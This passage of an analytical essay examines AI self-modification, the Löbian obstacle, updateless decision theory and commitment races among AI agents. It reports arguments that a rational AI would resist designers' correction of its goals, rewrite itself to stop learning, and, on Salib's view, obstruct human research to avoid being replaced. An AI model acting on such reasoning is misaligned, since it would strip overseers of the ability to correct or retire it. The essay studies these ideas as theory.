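Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best program will adopt only programs that choose equally well by its original goals, though it might still rewrite itself to run faster. Self-modification is therefore harmless if the agent foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its current goals. The proof covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a later program could behave badly in situations that it would never meet. In the model, the agent also knows exactly what each change will do. In the cost condition, *r* would be zero.

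A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct mistakes in its goals. If they designed it to learn its goals gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning, for much the same reason that the discounting agent freezes its weights.

This agent has no Newcomblike reason to change itself, because Everitt and colleagues assume that what it observes depends on its actions in the world and not on its changes to itself. A predictor who reads the agent's code would violate this assumption, since she would be more likely to fill box B if the agent had rewritten itself to take one box. In their model, box B is equally likely to be full whichever program the agent installs, so installing a one-boxing successor could only lose the agent $1,000. They regard the assumption as mainly technical, and reasonable if the outside world has no access to the agent's internal workings.

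Their agents also discount exponentially, so the passage of time gives them no reason to change either. The theorem therefore describes agents that have no reason to modify themselves. But once a predictor can read its code, a CDT agent that foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current goals will become Son-of-CDT.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model but allow the agent to make mistakes. The agent gets between 0 and 1 units of utility at each step, and its discount factor is γ, so it can never expect more than 1/(1 − γ) in total. An imperfect optimiser starts on a course whose total discounted utility is within *e* of the best available. By step *t*, the value that it is missing from that step onwards can average as much as

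$$\min\left(\frac{e}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The possible loss grows because the agent discounts it. A loss of 50 units when it happens may be less than *e* when discounted to the start, so the agent can accept a successor that will cause it. With *e* = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the agent could even accept a successor that would fail completely from the second step onwards if it made an observation that has a 0.1% chance, because the expected loss is only 0.099.

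An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong goals behaves differently. If its utility at each step is never more than *e* away from the right figure, it loses at most

$$\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

This limit doesn't grow with time, because the agent never adopts a successor that is worse by its own nearly correct goals. The limit for an agent with mistaken beliefs doesn't grow either. With *e* = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, no agent can lose more than 100.

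| Step | Largest loss for an imperfect optimiser | Largest loss for slightly wrong goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 20 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 500 | 15 | 20 |
| 700 | 100 | 20 |

Only the imperfect optimiser's possible loss grows, and it reaches its ceiling of 100 after about 688 steps. The two columns of the table start so far apart because *e* is 0.1 out of a total of 100 for the optimiser, but 0.1 out of at most 1 at every step for the agent with the wrong goals.

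These are upper limits on the loss, and a typical agent might lose far less, though Tětek and colleagues show that some agents come close. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent along the way. Judged by its initial standards, the agent never loses more than 0.1, however long it runs. The later losses matter to people who care about the distant future and gave the agent a discount factor only to make planning easier. A lower discount factor makes the problem arrive sooner. If γ is 0.9, the possible loss reaches its ceiling of 10 after about 44 steps.

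Repeated rewriting also increases the risk of ordinary programming errors. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault is 9.5% over 100 rewrites and 63% over 1,000. An agent that switches once to a rule it will never want to change takes the 0.1% risk only once.

### Proving that a successor is safe

An agent might try to remove the risk by rewriting its code only after proving that the new code will do better. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed such an agent, called the Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, explain why this approach is difficult and call the difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*, after the logician Martin Löb.

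Suppose an agent has a safe default action and does something else only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. It is considering a successor that works the same way.

1. The agent wants to prove that the successor will always do at least as well as the default.
2. It can see from the successor's code that the successor will depart from the default only if it has a proof.
3. So the agent has to show that if the successor proves that an act is good enough, the act really is good enough.
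4. If the successor uses the same axioms, the agent has to show that its own axioms can be trusted on such questions.

According to Löb's theorem, a consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent can't prove that every act the successor might take is good enough, since some aren't. So it can't complete step 4 and has to reject a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

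One response is to give the agent an extra axiom stating that anything its successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same axioms, including the new one, the system becomes inconsistent and can prove anything. Fallenstein and Soares use their *procrastination paradox* to show how this sort of trust can go wrong. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't mind when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or find a proof that a later version will press it. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent concludes that it can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button.

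This agent waits because it trusts its successors too much, not because its planning horizon keeps moving, as happened with the agent that waited forever to cash in. If it reasons from the standard axioms of set theory, it can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. The obstacle that stops it from approving good successors also prevents this mistake.

One partial solution is for the agent to start with a strong set of axioms and give each successor a slightly weaker set, which can be proved trustworthy from the stronger one. An agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. A more promising one uses an endless series of sets of axioms. Each set can be used to prove the next trustworthy, but only for certain kinds of statement, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before time *t*" for every *t*. An agent using this method could justify an unlimited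 number of rewrites.

An agent that follows the cost condition doesn't need a proof, because it can accept a small risk of a faulty successor. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Reasoning with probabilities may not remove every difficulty, since Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system designed to avoid the obstacle runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

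Demski and colleagues look for properties that *tile*, meaning that an agent with them isn't motivated to change them. Besides their result for UDT 1.1, they prove that UDT 1.0, the version that chooses each response separately, wouldn't strictly prefer to modify itself under certain assumptions. In one version of the proof, they assume that the agent never gets stuck in a coordination failure like the one with the red and green buttons. They admit this is too close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

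In a more realistic version, the agent doesn't know what it will choose later, but knows that it will use UDT 1.0 to choose. The proof for this version needs other strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and it can't trigger further modifications. The agent must also be able to estimate how valuable its later choice will be without knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call their results "mathematical sketches".

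They expect that any realistic theorem will need some limit on self-modification. An agent can't learn by experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because some of the consequences are always still to come. Their theorems also start with an agent that already follows an updateless rule. A CDT agent that wants to switch to a new rule still has to check that it has written the new program correctly.

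Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that nobody can permanently certify a self-modifying general AI as safe. He treats safety as a property of the outputs a program produces for each input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has such a property, unless every program has it or none does. He uses the theorem to prove that, under some conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next self-modification will change the program's safety status.

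He concludes that even if we know that a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether it will still be safe after the next change. But one of his own examples is a counterexample. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and self-modification deletes its answers for every input except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so if we know that a program is safe now, we can predict without any calculation that it won't be safe after the change. Whether it was safe in the first place is the undecidable part.

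The theorem applies only to a test that has to work on every possible program. An agent choosing a successor can reject every program it doesn't know how to check. This may rule out some good successors, which reduces the gain from self-modification but doesn't make self-modification impossible.

### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

Many writers on AI risk expect a capable AI to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) uses these writers' other arguments to challenge that expectation. If people can't be sure that a more capable AI will share their goals, an AI can't be sure that its improved successor will share its own. The successor might use up resources the original AI needs, or destroy it.

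An AI might try to solve this by training the successor on the same task its own developers set. Salib thinks this would fail because trained systems often learn a goal that only correlated with success in training. Researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they put it in a world with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

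Suppose developers train an AI to make paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into the shape of a clip. It trains a more capable successor on the same task, and the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting. The successor is better by the developers' standard but worse by the first AI's, because it uses up metal that could have been bent.

Whether an AI refuses to improve itself therefore depends on which abilities it gains first. If it understands the danger before it can make a successor share its goals, it will wait. Salib thinks this order is the most likely, because most people can follow the argument that a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can build an AI better than the current best, and nobody knows how to guarantee its goals. He predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the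 AIs are the ones who decide.

Salib considers several ways round this. An AI could run the same program on faster hardware, which he accepts is less risky, but it might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and running much faster might change what it values. It could also make exact copies of itself. But if its goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, each copy will aim to maximise the metal that the copy bends, and will compete with the original for metal.

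Competition could also force AIs to improve themselves against their wishes. Salib replies that they might cooperate to prevent this more easily than people do, partly because there would be few of them at first and partly because they might be able to read each other's code, though he acknowledges in a footnote that this might be difficult. The second reason fits badly with his claim that an AI can't guarantee its successor's goals because nobody can find a trained system's goals among its billions of parameters. If AIs could read one another's intentions in their code, they could probably check a successor's goals too.

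The argument is stronger for some kinds of self-modification than for others. If programmers wrote an agent's decision rule as a separate piece of code, the agent could change the rule without touching its goals, and Salib's worry would hardly arise. A trained neural network has no such separate code, so it might have to change the rule by training itself further, which could also change its goals. If this training had a 5% chance of ruining the $10 million business, the expected loss would be $500,000. The agent would still accept that risk if it were certain to meet the 90% predictor, but not if the chance of meeting it were only 2%.

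Refusing to change is also a poor way for an AI to protect its goals if it expects its developers to replace it. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones, and he sees this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research. The same prospect could just as well lead an AI to risk creating its own successor, since a successor that shares some of its goals may be better than one that shares none.

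### What present AI systems can change

The agents in these arguments can rewrite any part of themselves. Most current AI systems use a language model, whose behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers set in training. A model in ordinary use can't change its weights, but if its developers allow it, it can save notes for later sessions, revise the prompts that it or its copies will receive, and edit the code that connects it to its tools.

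The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, edits the code around its language model. It is named after Schmidhuber's design but uses tests instead of proofs. A coding agent proposes a change to its own program, and the system tries the new version on programming tasks and keeps it if it works. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model itself stayed the same throughout. The researchers also chose the tests and wrote the procedure that picks which version to modify next. A new version with a different decision rule would therefore spread only if it wrote better code.

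Surrounding code can bind a system more reliably than saved notes can. If a model leaves itself a note to pay a driver, a later session can read it, reconsider and keep the money. Code that automatically sends the payment removes that choice if the later session can't edit the code. A model with no lasting record is in the same position as Sleeping Beauty on Monday, because its next session won't know what the current one decided.

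Developers decide which model to train next, how to train it and when to retire the old one. A model may still influence these decisions through the advice it gives or the code it writes. Tětek and colleagues count influencing a human controller or the development of a future AI as an indirect form of self-modification. But a model could give its successor a different decision rule only through people, who could refuse or choose a different successor.

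## The cost of committing before learning

Even if an agent could rewrite itself without using any resources or risking a mistake, it might regret doing so. Its successor would carry out a plan based on what the agent believed at the time, when it may have known very little. The condition *q* *G* > *C* + *r* *S* accounts for the resources the edit uses and the risk of a faulty successor, but not for the risk that a successor works perfectly and follows a bad plan.

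### Why a perfect planner can commit at once

An agent with unlimited ability to plan wouldn't have this problem, because it could bind itself to a plan that responds to what it sees, such as "take the umbrella if there are clouds". For every way of staying flexible, there is a plan that leads to the same actions, so committing to the best plan is never worse than staying flexible.

Real agents can't compare every plan. An agent that will make ten yes-or-no observations and then choose between two acts could see 1,024 different sequences of answers, so it would have 2<sup>1024</sup> plans to compare, a number with 309 digits.

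Savage thought his own theory of rational choice had this limit. He summed up planning everything in advance with the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposite approach with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". His son quotes him in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) as saying that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" or play a game of chess by the first principle. Binmore argues in *Making decisions in large worlds* that when an agent can't always look before it leaps, we need to go beyond the standard theory to say what is rational.

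An agent may also fail to think of a possibility. A player might plan several moves ahead in a board game and then discover a rule that forbids one of them. The plan doesn't cover this case because the player had never given the rule any probability, even a low one. Philosophers have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence, but Pettigrew says in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that they have no satisfactory account of how to respond to a possibility one had never considered.

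Possibilities that the agent *has* considered can cause trouble too. Demski gives an example in *In defense of open minded UDT*. Suppose an agent starts out with a 1% probability that it will find itself in a world where lizards pay $1 million to anyone whose policy is always to act on their latest information. In fact it lives on Earth, where a predictor offers it the counterfactual mugging described earlier. Under the agent's starting probabilities, a plan to pay has an expected value of about $4,900, while a plan to refuse has an expected value of $10,000, all of it from the lizards. An updateless agent will therefore refuse on Earth, no matter how much evidence it collects that there are no lizards.

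An agent that wants to learn from experience has to start by taking many strange possibilities seriously, and any of them could have this effect. Demski argues that people who recommend updateless choice usually assume the agent already has sensible beliefs about the problem it faces. But the agent would have had to learn those beliefs, and a purely updateless agent may never act on them.

In another of his examples, the predictor comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have given the agent $10,000 every week. Evaluated from before the toss, each payment looks as good as the first, so an updateless agent keeps paying forever and has spent $10,400 after two years.

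A defender can say that each payment was part of a good bet. That defense is harder to make if the predictor used a distant digit of π instead of a coin. The 50% probability then meant only that the agent hadn't yet calculated the digit. Once it has, it knows that the world in which it would have won was never possible.

### Commitment races

An agent in this position would like to learn more before committing, but Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that other agents may give it a reason not to wait. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to a threat whenever it expects resisting to be worse. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

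His standard case is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash.

Suppose each player gets 3 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. An agent has to decide whether to bind itself to holding firm. There is a probability *q* that the other player has already done so unseen, and otherwise the other player will yield. Binding then pays 4 with probability 1 − *q* and nothing if they clash. An agent that stays free and yields gets 3 if the other yields and 1 if not. So

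$$\text{bind: } 4(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{stay free: } 3(1-q) + q = 3 - 2q$$

and binding is better only when *q* is below 0.5.

| Chance that the other is already bound | Bind | Stay free | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The other player faces the same choice. If each thinks the other has probably not bound itself, both bind and both get 0. If each binds with probability 0.5, neither can do better by changing, but both bind a quarter of the time and each expects only 2. If neither had been able to bind itself and both had yielded, each would have got 3. So the ability to commit can leave both players worse off.

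The last column is for an agent that finds out whether the other player is bound before it decides. It binds itself only if the other player hasn't, and expects 4 − 3*q*, which is never worse than the alternatives. But if the other player knows that the agent checks, that player can bind itself and be certain of getting 4. Then *q* rises to 1 and the agent gets 1, so the agent does better if others know that it doesn't check.

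Kokotajlo uses "first" and "later" to refer to how much each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, not to clock time. An agent that chooses by consequences may discover, just by thinking carefully about its opponent, that the opponent won't back down, and it will then give way. It therefore has a reason to bind itself before it learns about the opponent, although it would choose its commitments better if it thought for longer.

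Agents can also clash when neither is trying to exploit the other. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One accepts demands up to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other sets the limit at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

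Suppose either AI could get at most 10. One possible deal gives A 8 and B 6, and another gives them about 6.7 each. A follows Nash's rule, which favors the deal with the larger product of payoffs (48 rather than about 44), so it insists on 8. B's rule favors the equal deal, so it insists on 6.7. Both rules are respectable, and B would lose only about 0.7 by accepting A's deal, but both AIs have committed to fight rather than give way.

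### How serious the race is

Kokotajlo argues that threats and damaging fights, which are fairly rare among people, may not be as rare among AIs, because people can't easily make lifelong commitments, whereas an AI can alter its code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't do it. He states his claims tentatively and doesn't say that disastrous commitments are the most likely outcome.

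Others deny that the agents need to hurry. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an agent has only two deadlines, neither of them urgent. It should settle its commitment before it learns anyone else's by simulating them, and before its own reasoning takes so much computation that nobody else can simulate it. On this view, the examples in which a hasty agent wins are misleading because they feature agents so simple that anyone who thinks about them at all can see they won't back down.

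If this is right, an agent can finish most of its thinking before it considers its opponents. But it has to know in advance which thoughts are safe, and even general reasoning about bargaining can teach it something about what a typical opponent will do.

Yudkowsky thinks that only agents with a foolish way of responding to commitments will get into these races. Suppose two players must divide $10, and one demands $6 when the other thinks $5 is fair. Yudkowsky would have the second player accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player can then expect slightly less than $5 on average, so it would have done better to ask for an even split, however early it committed.

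The same idea works in the game of Chicken above. When the agent meets a bound opponent, it can hold firm with a probability slightly above 1/4 instead of always yielding. The opponent then expects slightly less than 3 from binding itself, which is less than it would get if both stayed free. If the opponent binds itself anyway, the agent expects about 0.75 instead of 1, which is a small loss for a deterrent. If two agents merely disagree about what is fair, most of their deals still go through.

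It deters only opponents that take account of it before they bind themselves. One critic pointed out that an opponent may have committed itself early for the same reason as everyone else, and may refuse to reconsider for fear of losing its advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle such cases well, but he wasn't confident that the first powerful AIs would be such agents. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, doubted that Yudkowsky's reasoning generalises. Yudkowsky said he was describing properties a solution should have and hadn't derived a solution from first principles.

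### Soto's argument against complete updatelessness

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that no agent can have all the benefits of both learning and commitment. Only an agent that never changes the beliefs it uses to judge its plans is sure to avoid reversals like the one in counterfactual mugging. So complete updatelessness is the only stable arrangement, and an agent that adopts it must keep judging its plans by the beliefs it had at that time.

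These beliefs may be very poor. An agent that discovers commitment races might bind itself after three seconds of thought because thinking longer seems dangerous. Two agents may also start from different beliefs. If each begins with *q* below 0.5 in Chicken, both bind themselves, and neither reconsiders when it sees what the other has done.

Soto argues that an agent that learns everything and then decides what to use still faces the same problem when it makes that decision. If its decision about whether to ignore a threat depends on what the threat is, opponents can still influence the decision by choosing their threats. If the decision doesn't depend on the threat, the agent has in effect settled its response before learning anything.

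Yudkowsky objected that updateless choice has nothing to do with refusing to learn. An updateless agent takes in new information and responds to it as its earlier self would have wanted. This protects it from being harmed by information, since knowing more no longer leads it to act against its earlier plans. It should never have to stay ignorant, unless someone accepts a loss to punish it for knowing something.

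Soto accepted this account of updateless choice and admitted that calling such agents scared of information was a caricature. But he thought the difficulty remained, because the early agent still has to decide which information may affect which choices, and how. Letting its acts depend on what others do helps it respond well to them but may let them exploit it, while ignoring what they do makes it harder to exploit but may lead to needless conflict. No rule settles this for every set of beliefs, so agents with different beliefs will choose differently and may fail to coordinate.

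Yudkowsky's reply is correct about an agent whose early beliefs are good enough to plan from, but it doesn't help the agent that believes in lizards. Although that agent learns that it is on Earth and isn't afraid to know it, its earlier self has already decided to refuse the predictor.

Greater intelligence may not remove the problem. Soto argues that as a Go program improves, beating a human gets easier but beating a copy of itself does not. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share. He put the chance at below 50% that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate without commitment races.

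Soto also doubts that competition favours agents that commit completely. A gambler who stakes everything each round on an even-money bet that she wins 60% of the time has the highest expected wealth, but she has less than a 1% chance of having anything left after ten rounds. Gamblers who stake only part of their money last longer. An agent that commits itself permanently is also betting heavily on its early beliefs. But flexible agents may lose their resources to others who exploit them, and Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

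### Commitments that leave room for revision

An agent can be partly updateless in many ways, updating on some information but not the rest. *Doubts about Updatelessness* suggests a principle for choosing what to update on, using a small version of counterfactual mugging. A predictor looks at a random bit. If it is 0, she asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, she gives the agent $2, provided that the agent would have paid her if it had been 0. An agent that always pays when asked gains $0.50 on average. Now suppose the agent can first look at another bit, which matches the predictor's 75% of the time.

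| What the agent sees | Value of a plan to pay | Value of a plan to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.25 | $0 |
| 0 | −$0.25 | $0 |

An agent that looks first and then chooses its plan will pay only when it has seen a 1. Its average gain is $0.625, so looking is worth 12.5 cents. This assumes that the predictor leaves the extra bit as it really was when she works out what the agent would have done. If she changes it to match, the agent does better by choosing its plan before looking. So the agent should learn everything its predictors will hold fixed, then choose a plan for the rest. This requires knowing how its predictors reason, which is easier with one familiar predictor than with strangers.

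*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) is about possibilities the agent had never considered. Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first. She gets 0 if she holds firm and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he holds firm, and −10 if they crash. She plans to hold firm whatever he does, because a normal predictor who foresees this will swerve. She hasn't thought of a "crazy" predictor, who never swerves.

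Then she sees the predictor hold firm, and it occurs to her that he may be crazy. A *closed-minded* agent would stick to its plan. An *open-minded* agent asks what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the start, and follows the plan that would then have been best. If that probability is *c*, always holding firm is worth −10*c*, and swerving when he holds firm is worth −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if *c* is above 10%. If *c* is lower, she holds firm and risks the crash, whereas an agent that responded only to what it saw would swerve whatever the value of *c*.

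A normal predictor can exploit this. If he knows that Alice will settle on a *c* above 10%, he can hold firm deliberately to give her the idea, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the plan that is best by its revised beliefs and be safe from this trick. They prefer to accept the exploitation, but add that an open-minded agent may still have reasons to close its mind later, for instance if others find a fixed policy easier to predict and so respect it more.

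Demski suggests that agents could learn with a delay, so that each new fact eventually changes the beliefs they plan from. With a delay of a year, the agent in the repeated mugging would pay $5,200 and then stop. An agent with this delay would also stop planning for the lizards a year after it had collected enough evidence against them. It would still pay Parfit's driver, because the trip into town takes much less than a year.

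The obvious objection is that any agent that updates, however slowly, has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski answers that this assumes the agent trusts its early beliefs. An agent can expect its later beliefs to be better without knowing what they will be, just as Alice can think that Bob is better informed without knowing what he knows. An updateless agent may also want to change itself if its early beliefs are foolish. Demski and colleagues have since proved, under strong assumptions, that some updateless agents wouldn't want to change themselves.

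*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) proposes a more specific compromise for an AI that has to learn what people value. Suppose people want either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and the AI will soon find out which. A universe of rainbows is worth 100 to people who want rainbows, and a universe of puppies is worth 90 to people who want puppies. Suppose also that people care as much about what the AI would have done in the other case as about what it actually does. Making what people turn out to want is then worth 95 on average, but always making rainbows is worth 100. An updateless AI would therefore make rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

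Under Demski's proposal, the AI treats the two hypotheses about human values as parties to a bargain. If no agreement is possible, the AI does what an ordinary updating agent would do, which here gives people what they want. It departs from this only if the change is better under both hypotheses, so it can't sacrifice one of them completely. The proposal fails if two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, because no change can be better under both. One commenter thought the updateless AI was right. He argued that if people really care equally about both cases, the AI should make whichever of the two things takes fewer resources. Demski replied that this would be an avoidable catastrophe if people's true values turned out to favour puppies.

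### When binding is worth the cost

The cost in premise (3) has to include *L*, the amount that the agent expects to lose because its successor can't make full use of what it learns later:

$$q\,G > C + r\,S + L$$

For the hitchhiker, *L* is close to zero. It knows what each of its two options in town leads to, and it is unlikely to learn anything on the way that would make refusing to pay the better policy. *L* is also close to zero in Newcomb's problem when the agent knows how the predictor works. In a negotiation with unfamiliar agents that may have already bound themselves, *L* could be larger than everything the agent hopes to gain. The agent can't calculate *L* exactly, because it would have to list possibilities it hasn't thought of, but it can look at how often similar problems have surprised it.

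This also weakens the case for one general rewrite. In the earlier example, ten separate edits cost $60,000 and a single new decision rule cost $15,000. But the new rule would commit the agent in advance to responses to problems it had never examined. If that commitment added more than $45,000 to the expected loss, the agent would do better to make the ten edits.

So premise (3) can be true of some problems and false of others for the same agent. The agent can rationally bind itself to pay drivers and take one box while staying free to bargain as it sees fit. It will then have modified itself, but it will still use its old decision rule for everything the edits don't cover.
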